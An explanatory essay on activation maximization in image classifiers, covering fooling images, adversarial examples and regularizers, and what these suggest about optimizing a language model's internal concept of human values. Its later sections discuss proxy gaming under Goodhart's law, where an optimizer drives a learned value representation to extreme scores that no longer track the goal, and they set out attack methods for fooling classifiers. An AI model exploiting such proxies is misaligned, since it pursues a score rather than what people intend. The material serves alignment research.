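# Activation maximization in image networks and what it suggests about optimizing a language model's concept of human values

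## How to search for the input that most excites a unit

Activation maximization is a way to find out what one part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher chooses a part whose activity is a single number, then changes an input, usually an image, little by little until that number is as high as the search can get it. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) named the technique, and researchers have since applied it mainly to image classifiers, often under the label feature visualization. It is relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because some proposals would use a language model's internal representation of human values as an optimizer's target. Years of work on image networks show what happens when someone optimizes hard for a number inside a network.

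### A trained classifier and its units

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and computes a score for each class it has learned. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a typical early classifier, trained on 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its top guess was wrong on 39.7% of the validation images.

An image network computes several layers of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the scores. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter matches at each position. One filter at one position is a neuron, and the same filter across all positions is a channel. A "unit" is anything in the network whose activity can be expressed as a number, including a neuron, a channel or one of the final outputs.

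The final scores come in two forms. The raw score for a class c is its logit, S_c, which can take any value. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each filter matches. The training program shows the network an image with a known label, computes how the error would change with a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation, the method for computing those derivatives, works just as well for the pixels. Activation maximization uses it to change the image while keeping the trained weights fixed.

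### The objective and the loop

Most versions of the search fit one formula:

x* = argmax_x [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is the input, f(x) is the activity of the chosen unit, and R(x) is a regularizer, a penalty that grows as the input departs from what the researcher prefers. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used a class logit as f and the sum of squared pixel values as R. Erhan and colleagues, instead of using a penalty, searched only among inputs with a fixed overall size (norm), ‖x‖ = ρ.

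A simple case shows why the search needs some limit. Suppose the unit is linear, so that f(x) = w·x + b for some list of weights w. With no limit there is no best input, because moving further along w always raises the activity. With the limit ‖x‖ = ρ, the best input is ρw/‖w‖. With a squared penalty it is w/(2λ). Both answers are pictures of the unit's own weights, differing only in contrast, and for a linear unit that is exactly what one would want to see. Units in deeper layers are not linear, and no such formula exists for them, so the search has to climb step by step:

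1. Choose a starting image x₀. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel at random between 0 and 1. Simonyan and colleagues began from an image of zeros, which in their data stood for the average training photograph.
2. Run the network forward on the current image x_t and read off f(x_t).
3. Run backpropagation from the unit down to the pixels. The result is the gradient ∂f/∂x, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the unit's activity would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
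4. Take a small step uphill: x_{t+1} = x_t + ε(∂f/∂x − λ∂R/∂x), where ε is the step size. If the bracketed value is 0.02 for one pixel and −0.01 for its neighbour, the step brightens the one and darkens its neighbour by half as much.
5. Enforce any hard limit. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the images in their dataset.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the activity no longer rises much or the allotted steps run out.

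Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 such steps for a typical picture. The loop finds a local peak, an image that no small change improves, which may not be the highest peak. Nothing in f keeps the image close to real photographs. Unless R does, the loop on a large classifier usually ends in a noise-like pattern that the network still scores very highly.

### Which number to maximize

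The same loop can raise quite different numbers, and the choice decides what question the picture answers.

| Target | What the search raises |
|---|---|
| Neuron | The activity of one filter at one position |
| Channel | The activity of one filter, added up over all positions |
| Whole layer | The squared activity of every neuron in the layer, added up |
| Class logit | The raw score S_c |
| Class probability | The softmax output P_c |

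Neurons and channels are good targets for studying a single component, and Olah and colleagues made most of their pictures with channels. Optimizing a whole layer amplifies whatever that layer already detects in an image, and this method produced the well-known DeepDream pictures. Optimizing a class's logit gave different results from optimizing its probability.

The usual explanation is that softmax makes a class's probability depend on the logits of the other classes. If a classifier with three classes gives "bell pepper" a logit of 2 and the others a logit of 1 each, the probability of "bell pepper" is about 58%. Lowering the other two logits to −3 raises it to about 99%, although the evidence for a pepper has not changed. A search that maximizes the probability can therefore succeed by removing whatever suggests the other classes, while a search that maximizes the logit has to add something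 that raises the pepper score itself. Simonyan and colleagues chose logits for this reason. They also tried maximizing probabilities and reported that the resulting images were not visually prominent.

Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits but were less sure why. They suggested that softmax may instead just be hard to optimize through. Softmax does weaken the gradient. The derivative of P_c with respect to its own logit is P_c(1 − P_c), so a class that starts with a probability of 0.001 passes back a gradient about a thousand times weaker than the logit would. But using the logarithm of the probability mostly fixes this, and when they tried an equivalent trick, they saw no improvement over raw probabilities. That result favours the usual explanation but is far from conclusive.

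Optimizing logits also has a drawback. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image optimized for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" output too, because the two antelopes look alike, and that a rival output can even end up higher than the target. They recommend optimizing the softmax output to find what is distinctive about a unit. The preference for logits is therefore a practical finding about picture quality under weak regularizers, and it does not show that the logit is the truer measure of what a network has learned about a class.

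### What the first researchers hoped to see

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call the images that make a cell fire strongly its preferred stimuli. With an artificial network, a researcher can use the gradient to build such an image instead of relying on finding one in a collection.

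Erhan and colleagues reasoned that the pattern a unit responds to most strongly "could be a good first-order representation" of what the unit does. They considered searching a collection for the real images that excite the unit most (its dataset examples), but this requires deciding how many images to keep, and working out what they have in common and which part of each excited the unit. A single synthetic image, the unit's ideal example, would resolve all three questions.

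In small tests, they trained two kinds of network without labels, some on 28×28-pixel handwritten digits and others on 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. They then ran the loop from nine random starting points for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because a unit in the third layer is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have had many separate peaks. Some of the third-layer patterns looked like rough digits, and others like detectors for corners. When they fed each finished pattern back into the network to check which units it excited, it was mostly the intended one.

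When Erhan and colleagues forced the pixels of their digit patterns to stay within the range of real images, the results got worse, so they left the values free. They accepted this because they wanted a picture of a filter and did not need a plausible photograph. Even in the earliest experiments, then, the most exciting input was one the network would never meet in its data. When they moved up to patches of 20×20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single answer. They suspected that the method had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple, and they doubted that one simple picture would be enough to describe a higher-layer unit on large images.

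Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to full photographs and to a network trained with labels, which made targets easier to choose because each output already had a name. Their stated goal was an image representative of a class according to the network's own scoring. With a penalty on pixel values, they obtained images that showed several aspects of a class's appearance together. Because the loop finds whatever scores highest, a person still has to look at the image to judge whether it is a good example of a goose or a pepper.

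### Features in a language model

A single neuron in a language model is often a poor unit to study because it can respond to several unrelated things. Image networks have the same problem. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in one that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and they suggested thinking in terms of directions instead. At any given layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, h, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that tracks some property of the text, and it is active to the extent that h has a component along it.

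A model can have many more features than dimensions. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, and since few features are active at once, they interfere with each other only a little. Researchers call this superposition, and it is why one cannot identify the features just by looking at individual neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on the activity of a language model whose own weights stay frozen. It has two halves:

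z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents, and the ReLU function sets every negative value to zero. The decoder then uses z to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the standard training objective, which is to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + αΣ|z_i|. The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes active latents, so the SAE has to reconstruct each h from only a few of them. The column of W_dec for latent i is that latent's direction in the model's space. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), z is typically 16 to 128 times as long as h, which is 64,000 to 512,000 latents for an h of 4,000 numbers.

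Researchers then look at the texts that excite a latent and try to identify what those texts have in common. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. The approach assumes that optimizing for reconstruction and sparsity yields the directions the model itself uses, a premise that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states explicitly. The training formula doesn't measure meaning, so if a latent appears to track honesty, that interpretation is still a hypothesis. But the latent's activity is a number that depends on the input, so it can replace f(x) in the objective above.

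### The proposal to optimize for a value representation

If a model already represents human values internally, perhaps nobody needs to write them down. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes finding the AI's internal concept of the desired target and the internal process by which it searches for plans, then rewiring that process to aim at the concept. He assumes that the AI has such a concept and that its search can take a new target. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values", and he does not consider the basic scheme robust enough for a superintelligence. He still kept it as the last step of his plan in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. Prasad and colleagues (2026) have already done something more modest, using a model's internal features as the reward in reinforcement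 learning to try to make the model hallucinate less. The worry about Wentworth's proposal is that a search for whatever most excites a value representation might find the equivalent of the noise-like images.

### Goodhart's law

That worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) restate it in terms of a goal G and a measurable proxy M. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing for M destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. They distinguish four mechanisms, two of which matter most here.

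Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose M = G + noise. Picking the case with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for high noise, so G will tend to be lower than M suggests. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, the expected G is exactly half of M, so selecting for a higher M still raises G on average.

Extremal Goodhart is worse. People observe the relationship between M and G in ordinary cases, and optimization then pushes M outside the range they observed. The relationship may have been a simplification that fit only that range, or different causes may affect G beyond it. In either case, G can stop rising with M, and can fall.

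Garrabrant illustrates both with basketball in *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group. Height helps in basketball, so it is a fair proxy for skill. But the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. This gap between height and skill is regressional. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. His case is extremal because, at his height, taller was no longer better.

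In a classifier, the "bell pepper" logit is the proxy, the presence of a pepper in the picture is the goal, and photographs are the ordinary cases. If the only error were regressional, the search should end on a picture of a pepper, though a less convincing one than its score implies. With extremal error, the search could end on a picture that has a huge score but contains no pepper.

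## What an unrestrained search finds

Image classifiers have the extremal kind of error, and it is easy to find. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that two well-known classifiers would label with high confidence. They had hoped the results would be recognizable, but most looked like static or abstract patterns. They called pictures that people can't recognize but a classifier labels with near certainty "fooling images".

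### Evolving images for a classifier

One of the classifiers, LeNet, identifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and gets 0.94% of them wrong. The other, AlexNet, sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes, and its top-ranked class is wrong 42.6% of the time.

Most of the searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image found so far for each class. In each round it picks one of these images at random, makes a randomly altered copy and runs the classifier on the copy. If the copy gets a higher softmax probability for some class than that class's current best image did, it replaces that image. The algorithm uses only the classifier's final outputs, not its gradients, so its results can't be a side effect of backpropagation.

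Nguyen and colleagues tried two encodings, or ways of representing an image so that evolution can mutate it. The direct encoding lists every pixel's values, which start as random noise. The indirect encoding is a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Evolution changes the CPPN, and because one CPPN produces the whole image, a single mutation affects many pixels at once. The images tend to be regular. For example, a sine function in the CPPN produces repetition, and a Gaussian produces symmetry.

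CPPNs can produce recognizable images. People on the website PicBreeder had bred CPPN images by repeatedly picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for such an image was often related to the name its breeder had given it. So if a CPPN search ended on an unrecognizable image, it wasn't because the encoding couldn't produce a recognizable one.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
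|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on all real photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. A typical evolved CPPN image therefore scored about as high as a correctly classified photograph.

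The direct encoding did badly on most ImageNet classes, but for 45 of them it reached at least 99% confidence with images that resemble television static. The poor results were probably due more to the search than to AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little noise. It reached 99.99% confidence for the classes they showed, with mostly unrecognizable images. Adding a regularizer made the images easier to recognize and slightly lowered the confidence.

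The CPPN search was least successful with dogs and cats. ImageNet has many classes of each, so AlexNet may have learned them more thoroughly. Softmax may instead be responsible, because it splits probability among many similar breeds. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

Some fooling images also fool networks they were not evolved for. Nguyen and colleagues took two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights and showed each the images evolved for the other. On average, the two networks agreed on the top label for 64.4% of the images, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreement was around 20%, still far above the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

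*SPOOF* (2025) repeated both evolutionary attacks on modern classifiers and still got high-confidence fooling images. The easiest network to fool was ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design now standard in language models. CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes and instead scores how well any image matches any caption, can also be fooled. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) found single images that score highly for many widely varying captions. People see either nothing recognizable in these images or something unrelated to the captions.

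### Retraining with a class for fooling images

One possible remedy is to train the classifier on its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues added CPPN images that had fooled a network to the training set as a new class, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and ran the evolutionary search again on that network.

Retraining an ImageNet network with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class worked fairly well as a defense. The new class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary one. The network's median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

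Retraining on fooling images did not stop MNIST networks from being fooled. The training set gained 6,000 fooling images for the second network and 1,000 more for each network after that, up to the fifteenth. Median confidence in fooling images started at 99.99%, dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, and was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though about a quarter of that network's training set consisted of fooling images.

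Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the difference arose because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. One of their follow-up tests supports this but also makes the ImageNet result look less impressive. They gave the retrained network 70 recognizable images from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the CPPN class. It had learned to detect the style of CPPN images, whether or not a person could see anything in them. A search that produces images in another style might therefore escape detection. *SPOOF* gives some reason to expect this. Retraining with an extra class made modern classifiers only partly resistant, and a new attack that changes very few pixels still succeeded with slightly more attempts.

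### Starting from a real picture instead

A year before the fooling images, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had run a closely related search from a different starting point. They took a real image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong class, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give the wrong answer:

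minimize ‖r‖, subject to class(x + r) = the wrong class, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. The search was only approximate, but it succeeded for every image tried on every network studied. For AlexNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The altered photographs looked unchanged to people, but AlexNet labelled all the ones shown in the paper "ostrich". The paper called such inputs adversarial examples.

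The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. On MNIST, changes chosen to cause errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

Adversarial examples and fooling images come from much the same kind of optimization. The search for an adversarial example starts from a real picture and must stay close to it, and the classifier's label changes even though the content does not. A fooling image usually starts as noise or a blank image and ends up far from any real picture, where the classifier confidently assigns a label although there is nothing to label. Activation maximization without a regularizer is this second kind of search. Adversarial examples are still relevant to it because they show that misleadingly high scores also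 exist right beside real data, so keeping the search close to real photographs would not be enough to make the score trustworthy.

Szegedy and colleagues also ruled out overfitting to the training images as the sole explanation for adversarial examples. They trained networks on separate halves of MNIST, made adversarial examples for one and scaled up the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. They guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets near virtually every image, which random sampling almost never hits.

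### Many small changes that add up

Nguyen and colleagues begin their explanation of fooling images with the boundaries that a classifier learns to draw between classes. These boundaries divide up the entire space of possible images. The region that belongs to "starfish" can be much larger than the part of it that contains photographs of starfish, and a search can go deep into the rest. The size of the region makes fooling images possible but doesn't explain why the classifier is so confident there.

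Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly in a space with very many dimensions. Suppose a linear unit has score w·x, and each of its n inputs can change by at most ε. The score rises most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, the score rises by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same.

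A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.01, with a mixture of signs, and that each value moves by 1/255, a single brightness level. Moving each value in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is

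(1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015

which is almost 400 times smaller. If the score is a class logit and the other logits stay where they are, a rise of 5.9 multiplies the odds of that class by about 365. That takes a class from a probability of 1% to about 79%, with a change nobody could see.

The same unit also shows how a fooling image can arise. If the search starts from a uniform grey image, with every value at 0.5, and goes as far as it can, it will push each value to 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its weight, and the score will rise by about 753. A random pattern of zeros and ones would typically change the score by about 2. Unless the signs of the weights happen to form a picture, the resulting image will look like static. Goodfellow and colleagues give a real example, a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s that was wrong on only 1.6% of the digits. The sign pattern of its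 weights has no readily visible connection with 3s and 7s, but it is the most damaging change for a given ε, and applying it with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

Deep networks consist largely of linear parts, which are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether this partial linearity is enough to make a network easy to fool. They computed the gradient once and moved every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign at that pixel. With ε = 0.25, this single step made a deep MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits. When they kept moving along the same line, the wrong answers formed broad continuous stretches, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

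Fooling images turned out to be even easier to make. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a deep MNIST network 10,000 samples of random noise, and it gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one gradient step from noise was enough to make a network see a chosen class 75.3% of the time. They concluded that the elaborate patterns in the evolved images came from the encodings and were not needed to fool a classifier. However, the 98.35% figure is for noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, so about two thirds of its values were outside 0 to 1, the range of real MNIST images.

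Another type of classifier, the radial basis function (RBF) network, provides evidence for the explanation. Its outputs fade with distance from certain stored points, so they can't keep growing as a linear function does. On the same noise, an RBF network made no confident errors. But RBF networks generalize poorly, so switching to them is not a practical fix.

In its strict form, though, the linear explanation is wrong. A network built from ReLU functions is made up of many pieces, and within each piece it is exactly linear. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed exactly where the straight line from an image to its adversarial version crosses from one piece into another. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did, whereas the strict explanation requires both ends to lie on the same piece. The gradients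 along the way differed from the starting gradient by over 250% on average. They also found that networks trained to resist adversarial changes behaved more linearly around real images than ordinary networks did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much linearity causes adversarial examples.

Their tests used fairly small networks, but they show that deep networks need not be close to linear around a real image. Many small changes to the input certainly add up in a single linear unit, and the success of one-step attacks shows that they also add up in deep networks. It is still unclear how much of deep networks' vulnerability this effect explains.

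### High confidence far from the data

For networks built from ReLU functions, there is a proof that confidence becomes extreme far enough from the training images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider what happens when someone takes an input x and multiplies all its values by a growing number α:

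1. The network has a finite number of linear pieces, and each piece is a convex region. A ray from the origin can't leave a convex region and come back to it, so beyond some α the ray stays in one piece for good.
2. In that last piece, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed.
3. For almost every x, one class has a larger v_k·x than all the others. Its lead over each rival grows in proportion to α.
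4. Softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 100%.

With two classes, for example, a lead that grows by 0.5 per unit of α gives a probability of 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20, ignoring the constants. The only condition is that no two classes share the same v_k in that piece, which is almost certainly true of a normally trained network.

The theorem is proven, but it applies to inputs of unlimited size. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. Their evidence for images is experimental. They scaled up random noise until their networks' confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and then forced the values back into the range from 0 to 1. Across four datasets, the networks' confidence was still above 95% for between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images.

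They also tried to fix the problem through training, and the results help explain why Nguyen and colleagues' extra class gave such uneven protection. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise images, its average confidence on such images fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. But a search that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 found nearby noise images with an average confidence of 98.5%. They then trained another network on the worst images such a search could find during training, and the same test gave 11.2%. Training against the search worked much better than training on a fixed set of examples, but larger scaling factors still raised the new network's confidence to 99.9%, as the theorem predicts.

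### Where the fine-grained noise comes from

Images made by gradient ascent are full of fine, high-frequency patterns. *Feature Visualization* attributes an important part of these patterns to strided convolution and pooling, two operations that most convolutional networks use to shrink an image as it passes through the layers. A strided convolution moves its filter several pixels at a time instead of one, and pooling replaces each small window of values with a single number, such as the largest.

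*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a minimal example. A 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16 × 16 image two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights. If the target is the sum of the filter's outputs, the gradient is 1 for three pixels in every 2 × 2 block and −1 for the fourth. Gradient ascent then adds a regular grid of dark dots to any image.

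Measurements on full-sized networks support this. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) tracked the gradient through a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and found that its high-frequency content jumped at each step that pooled by taking the largest value. Pooling by averaging produced less high-frequency content. These operations clearly put high-frequency patterns into gradients, but nobody has established how much of the noise in the finished images they cause, and *Feature Visualization* says this is not fully understood.

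They also can't fully explain fooling images. The CPPN images came from a search without gradients and consist of regular shapes and stripes, but AlexNet classified them with high confidence. A regularizer that only suppresses fine noise wouldn't prevent images like these.

### A mixture rather than pure noise

Unrestrained searches find some of what a unit detects. According to *Feature Visualization*, it tends to appear if the optimization runs long enough, although high-frequency patterns still dominate the image. The evolved images also contain traces of their classes. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on a white background. Among the digits, images for "1" tend to have vertical bars. People would not have guessed the photographic classes from the evolved images, but once they know the label, they can often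 see what the classifier picked up.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that we should expect this from a classifier, because the search only has to find features that set a class apart from the others, not assemble a whole object. The search can also use the same feature many times. In many of the CPPN images, removing some of the repeated elements slightly lowered the classifier's confidence, so the extra copies had been raising it, even though real objects rarely have so many of the same part.

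The final image therefore mixes exaggerated class features with patterns that have no visible connection to the class. Both contribute to the same score, and we can't tell from the score how much came from each. Some of what looks like noise may also predict the class in real photographs in ways that people cannot see.

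## Hand-made constraints that produced recognizable images

An unrestrained search finds some class features, but other patterns obscure them. Researchers made these features easier to see, without changing the network, by building simple knowledge about photographs into the search. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) explains that training leaves a classifier essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images it learned from, so the search should stay among natural-looking images. Nobody has a formula for the set of such images, so researchers used rough rules.

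### Limits on pixel values

The simplest rule is that photographs rarely contain extreme pixel values. Networks usually receive an image with the average training photograph subtracted, so a large value, positive or negative, means a pixel far from average. Simonyan and colleagues penalized the sum of squared values. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, got a similar effect by shrinking the whole image slightly after each step, multiplying it by 1 − θ. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, chose a steeper penalty:

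R(x) = Σ_i |x_i|⁶

Doubling a pixel's value multiplies this penalty by 64, compared with 4 for a squared penalty. The sharper penalty hardly affects values in the normal range and rises very fast beyond that range.

Limits like these stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture, but when Yosinski and colleagues made the shrinking too strong, the search failed. A bigger weakness is that the penalty ignores how the pixels are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of a mean-subtracted photograph doesn't change the penalty, so an image of static can have exactly the same penalty as a photograph of a face.

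### Total variation

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Mahendran and Vedaldi turned this into a penalty on the differences between neighbours, called total variation:

R(x) = Σ_{i,j} [ (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² ]^{β/2}

They developed it for a related task, reconstructing a photograph from a network's response to it, and then used it for activation maximization.

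The exponent β determines how strongly the penalty discourages sharp edges. Suppose the values along one row of pixels have to rise from 0 to 1. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the total for the ten steps is only 0.1, so gradual transitions are penalized less. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in their reconstructions, because it doesn't penalize a sharp change more than a gradual one of the same size and the network samples the image only at certain points. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

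The penalty is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines it with random transformations and a squared penalty on pixel values to visualize sparse-autoencoder features of an image network.

### Blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r that they applied to the image after each uphill step:

x ← r( x + η ∂f/∂x )

Here η is the step size, and r can be anything that makes an image slightly more regular, including operations that don't correspond to any penalty. Their most useful choice was a Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Broad shapes survive each blur, but fine patterns have to build up again. In their final settings, they blurred only every fourth step to save computing time.

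Blurring amounts to a squared penalty on an image's frequencies, heavier for finer detail, so it removes real edges along with the noise. Later work reduced the damage with a bilateral filter, a kind of blur that preserves edges.

Even a smooth image with moderate values usually has some faint pattern everywhere, because almost every pixel can add a little to the unit's activity. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to see only the main object, so they set weak pixels to zero. One version clips the pixels with the smallest values. Another clips those that contribute least to the activity. Measuring each contribution exactly would mean blanking one pixel at a time and running the network again, which takes 51,529 runs for a 227 × 227 image. They estimated it from a single gradient instead:

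contribution of a pixel ≈ | Σ_c x_c · ∂f/∂x_c |

where c runs over the three colours. Clipping assumes that an object fills part of the frame and that the rest can be blank, which is more a wish of the viewer than a fact about photographs. Too much of it made the pictures harder to interpret.

### Random shifts, rotations and rescaling

A frog is still a frog if the picture moves by a few pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the Google researchers behind DeepDream with using this fact, by shifting the image at random during the search. Later versions also rotate and rescale it. The search then maximizes the unit's average activity over random transformations τ:

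x* = argmax_x E_τ[ f(τ(x)) ]

The 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, moving two pixels at a time, shows why random shifts suppress noise. If pixel values range from −1 to 1, a grid of dark dots aligned with the negative weight gives an output of 4 at every position, while a plain white image gives only 2, so an ordinary search ends on the dots. Moving the grid by one pixel drops its output to 0. Averaged over the four possible alignments, the dots score 1 and the white image still scores 2, so a search with random shifts favors the white image.

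Unlike penalties on fine detail, random transformations of the image do not suppress edges. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximized AlexNet's "tree frog" output, adding random shifts gave larger and crisper structures. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rescaling by up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees, followed by a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

The method also works when a direction representing a concept replaces a single neuron as the target. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that simply maximizing an image's match with such a direction often produces high-frequency artifacts. With random transformations, the images contained exaggerated features related to concepts such as cars, cats and pool tables, though the images could still be hard to interpret.

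All these rules deal with small neighbourhoods or small movements. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for "bell pepper" often shows scattered pieces of pepper instead of a whole one. Extra pieces can raise the score, as the repeated elements in the evolved images did, so we can't tell from the picture whether the network also learned the shape of a whole pepper. Some researchers tried to get whole objects by starting from an average photograph of the class or by concentrating changes near the centre. These tricks helped somewhat but added settings to adjust.

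### From no constraint to real photographs

Olah and colleagues order these methods by how strongly they constrain the search. With no constraint, the search produces adversarial noise. Frequency penalties and random transformations come next, followed by learned models of natural images. The strongest constraint limits the search to images in a dataset.

Strengthening the constraint replaces one kind of error with another. A weak constraint lets the image contain whatever raises the unit's activity. If the unit responds to birds but not to branches, nothing pushes the search to draw a branch. The resulting image is good evidence of what activates the unit, but it may look unlike anything the network will process in use. A strong constraint produces realistic images, in which things that usually occur together appear together. If the photographs that most activate the unit all show a bird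 on a branch, a viewer can't tell which of the two the unit responds to. Realistic images are closer to how the network behaves in use, but they are also more likely to mislead a viewer about what causes that behavior.

### A different route to the same optima

Searching in a Fourier basis also gives cleaner pictures, but it does so without a penalty. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its light and dark bands fall). In photographs, low-frequency waves carry most of the energy. Olah and colleagues therefore let the search adjust a list of wave coefficients z instead of pixels, and gave low frequencies a larger scaling factor w:

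x = F⁻¹(w · z)

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The method also separates the colours, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. Searching in a decorrelated basis means adjusting coordinates that are no longer correlated.

Provided that no scaling factor is zero, every image corresponds to exactly one z. The network's response depends only on the image, so the highest-scoring image and all the local peaks are the same as before. But the search moves in a different direction at each step, because a plain gradient step changes each wave in proportion to the square of its scaling factor. If the scaling factor w is 1 divided by the frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency changes a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. The search can therefore reach a different local peak from the same starting image.

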